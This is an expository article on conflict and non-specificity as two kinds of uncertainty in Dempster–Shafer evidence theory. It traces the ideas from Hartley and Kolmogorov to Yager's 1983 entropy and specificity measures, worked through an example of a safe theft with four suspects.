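# Conflict and non-specificity: two kinds of uncertainty in evidence theory

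## What are conflict and non-specificity?

Conflict and non-specificity are two ways in which a body of evidence can leave a question open. Evidence is conflicting when parts of it support answers that cannot all be right. It is non-specific when it supports an answer too broad to settle the question, such as "it was one of the two cleaners". The distinction belongs to evidence theory, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty also called Dempster–Shafer theory or the theory of belief functions. Arthur Dempster laid the groundwork in the 1960s, in work on statistical inference with upper and lower probabilities, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Denœux (2021) writes in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* that a belief function amounts in a way to an assignment of probabilities to sets. Ordinary probability theory spreads belief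 over single answers, so it can represent only conflict. Evidence theory can also represent non-specificity because it assigns belief to sets of answers.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

Suppose someone has taken money from an office safe, and exactly four people could have done it: a, b, c and d. The frame of discernment, or frame, written Ω, is the finite set of mutually exclusive answers to the question, exactly one of which is true. Here Ω = {a, b, c, d}. Denœux follows Shafer in stressing that people construct a frame from what they know at the time. If a fifth person had a key and nobody knew, the frame is wrong, and no calculation within it will reveal the mistake.

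A mass function m gives every subset A of the frame a number from 0 to 1, under two conditions:

m(∅) = 0, and Σ m(A) = 1, summing over all A ⊆ Ω.

The mass m(A) is the share of belief committed to A and to no smaller subset of A. A subset with positive mass is a focal set, and a mass function and its focal sets together form a body of evidence. Many papers use the terms "basic probability assignment" for the mass function and "focal element" for the focal set. Four suspects have 15 non-empty subsets, so a mass function can have up to 15 positive values, while a probability distribution can have at most four.

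The words "and to nothing smaller" matter most in that reading. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, describes a murder case in which a witness testifies that the killer is a man. There are two male suspects, Phil and Tom, and the investigator judges the witness reliable to degree 0.7. The pair {Phil, Tom} therefore gets mass 0.7, and neither man gets any mass individually. The other 0.3 goes to the whole frame, since an unreliable witness's testimony has no bearing on who did it. If the police later clear Phil, the whole 0.7 passes to Tom. A probabilist who starts from even odds between a male and a female killer would calculate 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 for a male killer. Smets objects that the extra 0.15 would be relevant only if somebody had picked the killer at random from a half-male population.

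Denœux explains where such numbers come from by a comparison with games of chance. A Bayesian compares the case to one in which chance governs the truth, as if a lottery had selected the killer. In evidence theory, chance instead governs the meaning of the evidence. The testimony means "Phil or Tom" with chance 0.7 and means nothing with chance 0.3.

Two further functions summarise the masses for any proposition A:

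Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all non-empty B ⊆ A;

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅.

Belief, Bel(A), is the total mass that implies A. Plausibility, Pl(A), is the total mass compatible with A. Belief never exceeds plausibility, and Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). In Smets's case the proposition "the killer is a man" has belief 0.7 and plausibility 1, while "the killer is a woman" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.3. Nothing is lost in passing from masses to beliefs, because one can solve for the masses again. For a pair, m({a,b}) = Bel({a,b}) − Bel({a}) − Bel({b}), and in general

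m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A|−|B|) Bel(B), over all B ⊆ A,

where |A| is the number of members of A.

### The credal set

A mass function also determines a set of ordinary probability distributions, its credal set:

C(m) = {p : Bel(A) ≤ p(A) ≤ Pl(A) for every A ⊆ Ω}.

These are the distributions that respect every bound in the evidence. We can also build them by dividing each focal set's mass among the answers in it, in any proportions, and adding up what each answer receives. Dempster proved that this procedure produces exactly the members of the credal set. The credal set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member.

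Not every credal set comes from a mass function, though. Denœux gives a counterexample with two tosses of a fair coin, where the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. Each toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads under every admissible distribution. The lowest admissible probability of two heads is 0, since the second toss might always land opposite to the first. The lowest admissible probability of at least one head is 1/2, since the second toss might always repeat the first. No mass function has these four lower bounds as its beliefs. Half the mass would have to lie on sets inside "first toss heads" and half on sets inside "second toss heads", with none on sets inside both, so belief in "at least one head" would be 1 instead of 1/2. Credal sets are therefore more general than mass functions, and a measure of uncertainty that works for mass functions may not work for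 all credal sets.

People also disagree about what a credal set means. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, read one as a set of candidates for a true distribution that the reasoner does not know. Denœux calls the credal set of a belief function "purely formal", saying that its members have no particular interpretation in the theory. For example, one of the suspects is the thief, but there need not be a true probability distribution over the suspects.

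### Bayesian, vacuous and consonant evidence

Three special forms of evidence come up constantly.

Bayesian evidence has all its mass on single answers. The belief and plausibility of every proposition then both equal its ordinary probability, and the credal set contains only one distribution. In this sense, probability theory is a special case of evidence theory.

Vacuous evidence has all its mass on the whole frame, m(Ω) = 1. Every proposition except Ω has belief 0, every proposition except the impossible one has plausibility 1, and the credal set contains every distribution on Ω. This is how the theory represents total ignorance, and Smets argues that it is the only way to do so. Suppose three sheets of paper, labelled A, B and C, each have a proposition written on them, and you know only that exactly one of the propositions is true. By symmetry you believe each to the same degree, α.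 You also have no reason to believe "A or B" more or less than C, so it gets α as well. But belief in "A or B" is at least the sum of the beliefs in A and in B, so α ≥ 2α, and α must be 0. A probability distribution cannot meet these conditions, because giving each sheet one third makes "A or B" twice as probable as C.

Consonant evidence has nested focal sets, A₁ ⊂ A₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Aᵣ, each a looser version of the one before. It is equivalent to a possibility distribution, which is a function π that grades each answer from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible) and gives at least one answer the grade 1. To pass from masses to grades, let

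π(x) = Pl({x}), the total mass of the focal sets that contain x.

The members of the innermost set A₁ lie in every focal set, so their grade is 1, as the definition requires. For any proposition A with more than one answer, the smallest focal set that overlaps A is contained in all the larger ones, so they overlap A too. Pl(A) is therefore the total mass of that smallest set and the larger ones. Any answer that A shares with the smallest set has this total as its grade, and no answer in A has a higher grade. Hence Pl(A) is the largest π(x) among the members of A, and the grades of the single answers determine the plausibility of every other proposition.

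To recover the masses from π, we order the answers so that 1 = π(x₁) ≥ π(x₂) ≥ … ≥ π(xₙ), and give the set of the first i answers the mass π(xᵢ) − π(xᵢ₊₁), counting π(xₙ₊₁) as 0. Denœux gives an example with a frame of four answers, whose grades are 0.3 for a, 0.5 for b, 1 for c and 0.7 for d. The masses are m({c}) = 0.3, m({c,d}) = 0.2, m({b,c,d}) = 0.2 and m(Ω) = 0.3.

### Two classical measures

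Before evidence theory there were already two standard measures of uncertainty, for two different situations. If a reasoner has a single probability distribution p, the Shannon entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits, with terms of zero probability counting as 0. It is 0 when one answer is certain and reaches log₂ |Ω| when all answers are equally probable. If the reasoner knows only that the truth lies in some set A, the Hartley measure, which Ralph Hartley introduced in 1928, is

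log₂ |A|,

again in bits. It depends on nothing except how many answers remain. One answer gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit and four give 2.

The link between entropy and conflict is less obvious than the link between the Hartley measure and breadth. Klir (1999), in *Uncertainty and Information Measures for Imprecise Probabilities*, brings it out by rewriting the formula. Probabilities sum to 1, so p(x) equals 1 minus the probability of all the other answers, and

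H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ [1 − Σ p(y)], with the inner sum over all y ≠ x.

The inner sum is the amount of belief that contradicts x. The logarithm rescales that amount, and the outer sum averages the result over the answers. On this reading, Shannon entropy is the average conflict among the claims in a distribution.

Entropy and the Hartley measure give the same number for a set of equally probable answers. Two equally probable answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and two possible answers with no probabilities given have a Hartley measure of 1 bit. This makes the two measures easy to compare on one scale, but it hides the difference between knowing that two chances are equal and not knowing the chances at all. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's point that these are different states of knowledge, a distinction that is lost when both are represented by a uniform distribution.

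### Four versions of a theft

In the earlier example of the safe and its four suspects, the lock recorded one key card at the time of the theft, and the register of cards should show who held it. Two pages of the register list that card. One is current and the other is out of date, and the investigator has an even chance of guessing which is which. Varying the contents of the two pages gives four bodies of evidence.

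| Body of evidence | Masses | Bel and Pl of "a did it" | Conflict | Non-specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Split | m({a}) = m({b}) = 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (2) Coarse | m({a,b}) = 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (3) Disjoint pairs | m({a,b}) = m({c,d}) = 1/2 | 0 and 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| (4) Overlapping pairs | m({a,b}) = m({b,c}) = 1/2 | 0 and 1/2 | in dispute | 1 bit |

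In body (1), one page lists the card under a and the other under b. The evidence is Bayesian, and its credal set contains only the distribution (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), which has a Shannon entropy of 1 bit. Each page lists the card under a single person, so each focal set has one member and the non-specificity is log₂ 1 = 0.

In body (2), both pages record that a and b shared the card. There is only one focal set, so conflict is 0. That set has two members, so non-specificity is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The credal set now contains every way of dividing full belief between a and b, from certainty that a did it to certainty that b did, including the even split of body (1).

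Body (3) combines the two situations. One page has a and b sharing the card, and the other has c and d. Either way two suspects remain, which makes 1 bit of non-specificity. The pairs have no member in common, so exactly one of them contains the thief. Each pair is equally likely to be that one, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Klir uses a similar example, with two disjoint pairs of mass 0.5 each, and takes it as obvious that it contains 1 bit of conflict. He adds that all the conflict measures available at the time give that value.

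The measures will give different values for body (4), in which one page has a and b sharing the card and the other has b and c sharing it. The non-specificity is again 1 bit, since each page leaves two suspects. The two claims can both be true, if b is the thief, and the credal set includes the distribution that puts all belief on b, so in that sense there is no contradiction. But each page clears a suspect whom the other does not, so it would be odd to call the evidence entirely free of conflict. A measure that counts only disjoint focal sets as conflicting will give 0 here, and one that also counts partial overlap will give a positive value.

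The rule for consonant evidence recovers the original masses from plausibilities only when the focal sets are nested, and in body (4) they are not. The plausibilities of a, b, c and d are 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 0, which look like a possibility distribution, but the rule converts them into m({b}) = 1/2 and m({a,b,c}) = 1/2. This is a different body of evidence, in which belief that b did it is 1/2 instead of 0.

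### Other names, and another pair

The terminology is inconsistent. Klir and Parviz (2013), in *A Note on the Measure of Discord*, give "imprecision" as another word for non-specificity, and "discord" and "dissonance" as other words for conflict, before proposing a new measure called "strife". Dissonance, discord and strife are each names for both the general idea and a particular formula, and the three formulas do not always give the same value. Yager's *Entropy and Specificity in a Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1983) pairs "entropy" with "specificity", which is the opposite of non-specificity and is high when the evidence is narrow. "Conflict" can also mean disagreement between two separate bodies of evidence, which is a different quantity from conflict within one.

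Hüllermeier and Waegeman add "randomness" to the synonyms for conflict, which suggests a connection with the well-known distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance in the process itself, as with a coin toss, and no further information will remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is due to lack of knowledge, as when someone who knows no Swahili has to guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail, and further information can in principle remove it.

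Hüllermeier and Waegeman hold that conflict corresponds directly to aleatoric uncertainty and non-specificity to epistemic uncertainty, and *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) matches them the same way. The definitions alone do not settle whether this is right. Conflict and non-specificity depend on how mass is distributed across the subsets of a frame, whereas aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differ in where the uncertainty comes from and whether anyone could remove it. Body (1) has the same masses as a fair coin toss between a and b, but no coin toss decided who would open the safe, so it is unclear whether its one bit of conflict is aleatoric.

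## What did Kolmogorov separate in 1965?

Several recent machine learning papers trace the distinction between conflict and non-specificity to Andrei Kolmogorov's *Three approaches to the definition of the concept "quantity of information"* (1965), published in English in 1968 as *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*. The text supports only part of this reading. It defines an amount of information in three ways: by counting possibilities, by using probabilities, and by measuring the length of computer programs. Counting gives the Hartley measure and probabilities give Shannon entropy, so a later reader could easily see non-specificity in the first approach and conflict in the second.

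### Counting possibilities

In 1928 Ralph Hartley, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, proposed measuring information by counting the messages a sender could have chosen and taking the logarithm of that number. Twenty years later, Claude Shannon built information theory on probabilities, and Hartley's measure became less widely used. Vejnarová (2008), reviewing a book by Klir, calls Hartley's measure the "older brother" of Shannon entropy and says it is much less popular.

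Kolmogorov starts by counting the values a variable can take, which he calls the combinatorial approach. If a variable can take N values, its entropy is log₂ N, and learning its value gives that many bits of information. When several variables vary independently, their numbers of values multiply, so their entropies add. One of his examples is a string of k + 1 digits in which one digit is a 2 and each of the others is a 0 or a 1. The 2 can go in any of k + 1 places, and the other digits can be filled in 2ᵏ ways, so there are 2ᵏ(k + 1) strings, and each carries k + log₂(k + 1) bits. For k = 7, there are 1,024 strings of 10 bits each.

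He then defines the information that one variable conveys about another, still without probabilities. Some pairs of values (x, y) are possible and the rest are not. Once we know x, a certain number N(x) of values of y remain possible, and

conditional entropy of y given x = log₂ N(x);

information that x conveys about y = log₂ N − log₂ N(x).

In the theft from the safe, let y be the thief, who could be any of the four suspects, and let x be the entry on the current page of the register. Before anyone reads the page, the entropy of y is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An entry that lists a and b leaves 1 bit of entropy, so it conveys 1 bit of information. An entry that lists only a leaves 0 bits and conveys 2.

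Discussions of information theory usually pass over this approach quickly, Kolmogorov observes, but he thinks it important to emphasise its "logical independence of probabilistic assumptions". He supports the point with a coding problem. Take messages of n letters, and let pᵣ be the share of a message that consists of letter r. Suppose we know only that

−Σ pᵣ log₂ pᵣ ≤ h.

The left side has the form of Shannon's formula, but the pᵣ are proportions counted in a finished message, which need not have been produced by chance. For large n, the logarithm of the number of messages that meet the condition is about nh, so about nh binary digits are enough to encode any one of them. With two letters and h = 0.811, the condition means that one letter makes up at most a quarter of the message. A message of 1,000 letters then needs about 811 binary digits instead of 1,000, and designing the code requires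 no assumption about which messages are probable.

His other main example is the Russian language. M. Ratner and N. Svetlova had estimated how many grammatically correct texts of a given length one could compose from the words of a standard dictionary. Their result was about 1.9 bits per character, counting spaces, or roughly 2¹⁹⁰ texts of 100 characters. Experiments in which people guess how a literary text continues give lower figures, and tests at Moscow State University put the upper limit between 0.9 and 1.4 bits. Kolmogorov finds the gap natural, because literature has to satisfy many requirements besides grammar. He estimates that the conventions of a genre reduce the 1.9 bits to 1.1 or 1.2 at most, and that a poet needs about 0.4 bits of freedom per character to write in classical rhyming iambic tetrameter.

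In this example, entropy measures what Kolmogorov calls the "flexibility" of a language. A poet can have many grammatical sentences to choose from without being ignorant of anything, so even log₂ N in his paper does not always measure someone's uncertainty.

### Adding probabilities

The probabilistic approach treats x and y as random variables with a joint distribution, and replaces log₂ N with Shannon entropy. Kolmogorov grants that this gives a considerably richer theory. For instance, one can average the conditional entropy over the values of x and obtain a symmetrical measure of how closely the two variables are related. But he says that the success of the probabilistic approach has overshadowed the possible advantages of developing the combinatorial one.

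He connects the two approaches by an inequality:

−Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) ≤ log₂ N,

with equality when the distribution is uniform. The same holds for the conditional entropies. He gives no proof, but a short one is available. Shannon entropy is the average of log₂ (1/p(x)), and the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The average of 1/p(x) is Σ p(x) × 1/p(x), which is N if all N values have positive probability. For example, four suspects with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have a Shannon entropy of 1.75 bits and a combinatorial entropy of 2.

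Hartley's measure and Shannon's formula give the same value when all probabilities are equal, which is probably why some people regard the first as a special case of the second. Klir's *Uncertainty and Information* (2006) rejects that view and treats Hartley's measure as based on possibility, and useful with or without probabilities. Kolmogorov returned to the subject in *Combinatorial foundations of information theory and the calculus of probabilities* (1983).

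In the probabilistic approach, a clue x can convey negative information about y. This can't happen when we only count the possible values of y, because learning x can rule out values but never restore them. Suppose a is the thief with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. A clue that makes the two equally probable raises the entropy to 1 bit, so it conveys −0.53 bits. Kolmogorov calls this a paradox of the probabilistic approach and concludes that only the average over all values of x is a true measure of information.

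He also doubts that probabilities suit every question. They work well for bulk traffic such as congratulatory telegrams, where long-run frequencies can stand in for probabilities. But to measure the information in *War and Peace* this way, we would have to either choose a distribution over a set of "possible novels" or treat the book's scenes as a random sequence in which each scene has little connection with those a few pages away. Counting has the same problem, since it also needs a set of possible novels. For the hereditary information an organism carries, he notes that counting every form of life that has ever existed would give an upper limit of under 100 bits, which he calls ridiculously low.

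The algorithmic approach defines the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it, so it needs no set of alternatives. The information that x conveys about y is how much shorter the program for y can be when x is given. Both quantities depend on the programming method, but Kolmogorov proves that the best methods differ by no more than a constant, and he expects reasonable choices to agree on the complexity of *War and Peace* to within hundreds of bits.

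### Two claims about the paper

Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit Yager with distinguishing conflict from non-specificity within a credal set, and add that the "importance of this distinction was already emphasized by Kolmogorov". *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) has nearly the same sentence.

In 1965 Kolmogorov emphasised the distinction between two measures, log₂ N and Shannon entropy. Later writers generalised the first into measures of non-specificity and the second into measures of conflict. His paper contains a good argument against treating non-specificity as a minor variety of probabilistic uncertainty.

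However, he offers the two entropies as alternative descriptions of the same variable, not as two parts of the uncertainty in one state of evidence. If log₂ N were the non-specificity of some evidence and Shannon entropy its conflict, his inequality would imply that conflict can never exceed non-specificity. Body (1) of the theft, in which one page lists a and the other lists b, is a counterexample, with 1 bit of conflict and no non-specificity. Kolmogorov's combinatorial entropy, log₂ N, is 1 bit in this case because two people remain possible, whereas the non-specificity of a probability distribution is always 0. Log₂ N equals non-specificity when the evidence is a plain set, as in body (2), where both pages list a and b.

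Neither the combinatorial nor the probabilistic approach is enough on its own for body (3). One page of the register lists a and b, the other lists c and d, and each is equally likely to be the current one. The combinatorial approach cannot represent these probabilities, so it gives four possible suspects and an entropy of 2 bits, as if there were no register. The probabilistic approach needs a probability for each suspect, but the register gives probabilities only for the pairs. To get 1 bit of conflict and 1 bit of non-specificity, we have to use both approaches at once, with probabilities for the pages and a count of the suspects on each. Kolmogorov had what he needed for this calculation, because he defined the count that remains once x is known and he also averaged over x. But he averaged only the probabilistic entropies, and never put a probability on x while treating y only as a set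 of possibilities.

Kolmogorov also does not describe entropy as conflict, and his paper does not discuss pieces of evidence that contradict each other. Klir set out that interpretation in 1999, reading Shannon's formula as an average of conflicting claims.

The other attribution is harder to defend. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* states that "Non-specificity essentially varies with the size of the credal set" and cites Kolmogorov's paper. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) contains the same sentence with the same citation. Kolmogorov never considers a credal set, meaning a set of admissible distributions, or its size. In the probabilistic part of his paper, each variable has one given distribution. His combinatorial entropy does grow with the size of a set, but that set contains the possible values of a variable. When all that is known is a set of possible answers,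 the credal set contains every distribution over those answers, so the two sets grow together. This may explain the citation, but the connection depends on a theory of belief functions that Shafer published eleven years after Kolmogorov's paper.

Both attributions appear in passages that then equate conflict with aleatoric uncertainty and non-specificity with epistemic uncertainty. Kolmogorov's paper does not support this step, because he does not classify uncertainty by whether chance or ignorance produced it.

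### How the paper reached this literature

Researchers on non-specificity knew Kolmogorov's 1965 paper early on. Higashi and Klir, whom Harmanec (1999) credits in *Measures of Uncertainty and Information* with the first measure of non-specificity, cited it in the early 1980s along with Hartley's and Shannon's papers. Their measure applied to possibility distributions, and Dubois and Prade later extended it to belief functions. Higashi and Klir wanted to base a theory of information on possibility instead of probability, so a statement by Kolmogorov that information does not presuppose probability would have been welcome support. However, we can't tell from their reference list which of his points they used, and it is unclear whether the modern attributions come from their citation.

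Kolmogorov has a smaller role in the field's own surveys. Harmanec goes from Hartley and Shannon to Higashi and Klir without mentioning him, and Klir's 1999 overview mentions him for the axioms of probability. A 2007 tutorial by Klir, also titled *Uncertainty and Information*, comes closest to Kolmogorov's first two approaches. It describes two classical ways of formalising uncertainty. One divides the states of a system into possible and impossible, and the other distributes a total of 1 among them according to the evidence. Klir too treats these as separate theories, and says that different types of uncertainty coexist in the non-classical theories that came later, including evidence theory.

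## How did Yager measure the two in 1983?

In evidence theory, a single state of evidence can be both conflicting and non-specific. In 1983 Ronald Yager, a researcher in fuzzy set theory, proposed one measure for conflict and another for non-specificity. He started from the fact that Shafer's theory represents two older forms of uncertainty. Probabilistic uncertainty corresponds to Bayesian evidence, and possibilistic uncertainty to consonant evidence. Probability theory already had Shannon entropy as a measure, and Yager had recently defined one for possibility distributions, which he called specificity. Bayesian and consonant evidence are both special cases of a mass function, so he could try to extend each measure to all evidence.

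Yager describes Bayesian and consonant evidence as opposite extremes, since Bayesian focal sets are disjoint and consonant ones are nested. Evidence can be both Bayesian and consonant only if all its mass lies on a single answer, because two different single answers are never nested. He also shortens Shafer's term "basic probability assignment" to "basic assignment", worried that "probability" would give readers the wrong idea.

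### From the weight of conflict to entropy

Yager builds his entropy from a formula for disagreement between two separate bodies of evidence, m₁ and m₂. Let

k = Σ m₁(A) m₂(B), over all A and B with A ∩ B = ∅.

The weight of conflict between them is then

Con(m₁, m₂) = −log₂ (1 − k).

*Contradiction measures and specificity degrees of basic belief assignments* (Smarandache, Martin and Osswald, 2011) credits this formula to Yager, but Yager presents it as Shafer's. Liu and Yager also include it in their summary of Shafer's 1976 book, in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*, a 2008 collection that reprints the 1983 paper.

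Liu and Yager give an example with three suspects in a bank burglary, Tony, Smith and Dick. A witness who is 60% reliable saw a big person near the bank, which puts mass 0.6 on {Tony, Dick} and 0.4 on the whole frame. A blurred picture of the burglar's eyes puts 0.8 on {Smith} and 0.2 on {Tony, Dick}. The only disjoint combination is the witness's {Tony, Dick} with the picture's {Smith}, so k = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the weight of conflict is −log₂(1 − k) = −log₂ 0.52, or 0.94 bits. The weight is 0 when k = 0 and infinite when k = 1, where the two bodies of evidence completely contradict each other. The shares of belief that remain after each combination multiply, so taking the logarithm makes the weights add as more evidence is combined.

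To measure conflict inside one body of evidence, Yager compares the evidence with each of its own claims. Take a focal set A, and imagine a second body of evidence, m_A, that is certain of A and puts all its mass there. The weight of conflict between m and m_A shows how strongly the evidence as a whole contradicts A. The entropy of m is the average of these weights over the focal sets:

E(m) = Σ m(A) Con(m, m_A).

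This simplifies. The second body has a single focal set with mass 1, so k is just the total mass that m gives to sets disjoint from A. The rest of the mass lies on sets that overlap A, and that total is by definition the plausibility of A. Hence 1 − k = Pl(A), and

E(m) = −Σ m(A) log₂ Pl(A).

Yager uses natural logarithms, so his values need dividing by 0.693 to give bits.

If the evidence is Bayesian, the only focal set that overlaps {x} is {x} itself, so Pl({x}) = m({x}) and the formula becomes Shannon entropy, −Σ m({x}) log₂ m({x}). Klir later rewrote Shannon's formula with the same structure, as an average of the belief that contradicts each answer. That contradicting belief is k.

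In body of evidence (1) from the safe theft, one page of the register lists the key card under a and the other under b. Each suspect has plausibility 1/2, so the entropy is 1 bit. In body (3), one page lists a and b and the other lists c and d. Each pair has plausibility 1/2, so the entropy is again 1 bit. The entropy depends on whether the two pages share a suspect, not on how many suspects each lists.

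For fixed masses, the entropy is highest when the focal sets are disjoint, because any overlap between two sets raises the plausibility of both and so lowers their terms in the sum. With r disjoint sets, the highest value is log₂ r, reached when each has mass 1/r. A frame of N answers can contain at most N disjoint focal sets, which suggests that the entropy cannot exceed log₂ N, or 2 bits for four suspects. Yager believed this but did not prove it, because he could not rule out that a larger collection of overlapping sets might have a higher entropy.

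To show that E(m) is at most log₂ N, we can choose one member of each focal set and move the set's whole mass to that member, which produces a probability distribution p. The mass moved to the member chosen from A comes only from focal sets that contain this member and therefore overlap A, so the member's probability is at most Pl(A). Replacing each Pl(A) in the formula with this probability cannot lower the result, and it gives the Shannon entropy of p. Therefore E(m) ≤ H(p) ≤ log₂ N.

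### Evidence with zero entropy

Plausibility is at most 1, so no term −m(A) log₂ Pl(A) is negative, and the entropy is 0 exactly when every focal set has plausibility 1. A focal set has plausibility 1 exactly when no mass lies on sets disjoint from it, so the entropy is 0 exactly when every two focal sets share at least one member.

Consonant evidence always satisfies this condition, because the innermost focal set lies inside all the others. Suppose an informant names a as the thief, and the investigator considers the informant reliable to degree 0.8. The masses are m({a}) = 0.8 and m(Ω) = 0.2, and the entropy is 0 even though the thief's identity is still uncertain. Yager concludes that a Shannon-type entropy is a "meaningless or empty concept" in a theory that deals only with possibility distributions.

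Yager remarks that it "would be nice" if only consonant evidence had zero entropy, but gives a counterexample, citing Higashi and Klir. Its masses are 1/2 on {x₁, x₂} and 1/2 on {x₂, x₃}. This is body (4) in the theft example, where one page lists a and b and the other lists b and c. The pairs overlap, so both have plausibility 1 and the entropy is 0, but the evidence is not consonant because neither pair contains the other.

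That value is defensible for body (4), because b fits both pages, but it is harder to defend with three overlapping pairs. Suppose the register had three equally likely pages, listing a and b, b and c, and a and c. Abellán and Moral (1999), in *A Non-specificity Measure for Convex Sets of Probability Distributions*, use evidence of this form to make a different point, about non-specificity. Any two of the pages have a suspect in common, so the entropy is again 0. But no suspect is on all three pages, so whoever the thief is, they are missing from one page. Yager's entropy counts conflict only between pairs of disjoint focal sets, so it gives this disagreement no weight. Some later measures of conflict do count partial overlap.

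### Specificity

Yager had introduced specificity to measure how far a possibility distribution points to one and only one answer. For any number α from 0 to 1, let π_α be the set of answers whose grade is at least α. The specificity is the average of 1/|π_α| over all values of α:

S(π) = ∫ 1/|π_α| dα, from α = 0 to α = 1.

His example has four answers, which we can take to be the four suspects, with grades of 1 for a, 0.7 for b, 0.5 for c and 0.2 for d. All four reach any threshold up to 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.5 only a, b and c do, between 0.5 and 0.7 only a and b, and above 0.7 only a. The average is

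S = 0.2/4 + 0.3/3 + 0.2/2 + 0.3 = 0.55.

The widths of these intervals are the differences between successive grades, and those differences are also the masses of the equivalent consonant evidence: m(Ω) = 0.2, m({a,b,c}) = 0.3, m({a,b}) = 0.2 and m({a}) = 0.3. So the integral is the same as a sum over focal sets, in which we divide each mass by the size of its set. Nothing in that sum requires the sets to be nested, and Yager adopts it as the definition for all evidence:

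S(m) = Σ m(A)/|A|.

S(m) can be understood as the chance of guessing the thief correctly. Suppose the investigator finds out which page of the register is current and then picks a name from it at random. If the page lists two people and one of them is the thief, the guess is right with probability 1/2. S(m) is the chance of success averaged over the pages. It is 1 for body (1) and 1/2 for the other three bodies.

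Every focal set in a frame of n answers has between 1 and n members, so each term m(A)/|A| lies between m(A)/n and m(A). The masses sum to 1, and hence

1/n ≤ S(m) ≤ 1.

Specificity equals 1/n only if all the mass is on the whole frame of n members, which makes the evidence vacuous. It equals 1 only if every focal set has one member, which makes the evidence Bayesian.

The informant's tip about a has a specificity of 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 0.85. If the same informant had said only that the thief was a or b, the specificity would be 0.8/2 + 0.2/4 = 0.45. Specificity is higher when the informant is more reliable and when the claim is narrower. It also rises or stays the same when we lower the grades in a possibility distribution but keep the top grade at 1. If new information reduced the grade of c in the first example from 0.5 to 0.2, the specificity would rise from 0.55 to 0.60.

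Yager suggests that specificity measures how far the evidence has removed plausibility in excess of belief. He notes that the plausibilities of the single answers add up to Σ |A| m(A), the average size of a focal set. His description is roughly right, but the plausibilities of single answers do not determine the specificity. Each suspect has the same plausibility under body (4) as under the consonant evidence with m({b}) = m({a,b,c}) = 1/2, but the specificities are 1/2 and 2/3 respectively.

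### Why he kept two numbers

Yager proposes the pair (S, E) as a measure of the quality of evidence. The best possible value is (1, 0), which occurs only when the evidence is certain. If S = 1, the evidence is Bayesian, so E is its Shannon entropy, which is 0 only when one answer has all the mass.

| Evidence about the four suspects | Specificity, S | Entropy, E |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that a did it | 1 | 0 bits |
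| (1) Split | 1 | 1 bit |
| (2) Coarse | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| (3) Disjoint pairs | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| (4) Overlapping pairs | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Vacuous: all mass on Ω | 1/4 | 0 bits |
| Uniform: mass 1/4 on each suspect | 1 | 2 bits |

Either number can look perfect when the evidence is useless for finding the thief. Vacuous evidence has no entropy at all, because a reasoner who rules nothing out never contradicts themselves. Evidence that divides its mass equally among the four suspects has the highest possible specificity, and also the highest possible entropy. Yager explains the problem in terms of two aims, each desirable up to a point. Evidence should reduce plausibilities, but if it reduces them so far that nothing seems possible any more, it has become inconsistent. It should also be consistent, but not at the price of leaving everything possible. (In the printed text the symbol for entropy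 stands in the sentence about reducing plausibilities, where the argument calls for specificity.)

Smarandache and colleagues object that specificity gives different probability distributions the same value. With three possible answers, it is 1 for equal probabilities, for an even split between two answers, and for certainty. They find this counter-intuitive because certainty should be the most specific. But specificity is paired with entropy, which is 1.58, 1 and 0 bits for the three distributions, so the objection is less serious than it would be if specificity had to measure the quality of evidence by itself. The replacement they propose is 1 minus the distance between the evidence and certainty about its best-supported set. It gives 0.42, 0.5 and 1, as they wanted, but it no longer measures breadth alone, because conflict also lowers it.

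Yager does not discuss adding his two measures, and a plain sum would make little sense because high specificity is good while high entropy is bad. Specificity is also a ratio between 1/n and 1, whereas entropy is measured in bits. Most later writers instead measure breadth by the average of log₂ |A|, which is also in bits, so a sum is at least conceivable.

Bodies (2) and (4) both receive the pair (1/2, 0), although the pages agree completely in only one of them. The pair also leaves many comparisons open. Body (1) is more specific than body (2) but has more entropy, so neither is better on both measures. Yager says that evidence is of better quality the closer it is to (1, 0), but he doesn't say how to measure closeness. By ordinary distance, body (2) is closer, at 1/2 compared with 1 for body (1). With logarithms to base 16, however, the entropy of body (1) would be 1/4 instead of 1, and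 body (1) would be closer. Because this ranking depends on the base of the logarithm, it is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence.

### What later writers credit to him

In the 1983 paper, Yager describes entropy as a measure of the "dissonance" of evidence and specificity as an indication of the "dispersion" of belief, and he calls both measures of uncertainty. He also distinguishes probabilistic from possibilistic uncertainty, but these correspond to two forms of evidence, Bayesian and consonant, whereas conflict and non-specificity can occur together, as in body (3). However, he applies entropy and specificity to every body of evidence and shows that they can vary separately, so it is fair to credit him with the distinction between conflict and non-specificity in evidence theory, even though he didn't use the term "non-specificity".

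Abellán and Moral correctly say that Yager's 1983 paper distinguished the uncertainty that arises when focal sets do not intersect from the uncertainty that arises when they have more than one member. They call these "randomness" and "non-specificity", names that the 1983 paper does not use. Yager later accepted both names, writing with Liu that a belief function "has both randomness and non-specificity components".

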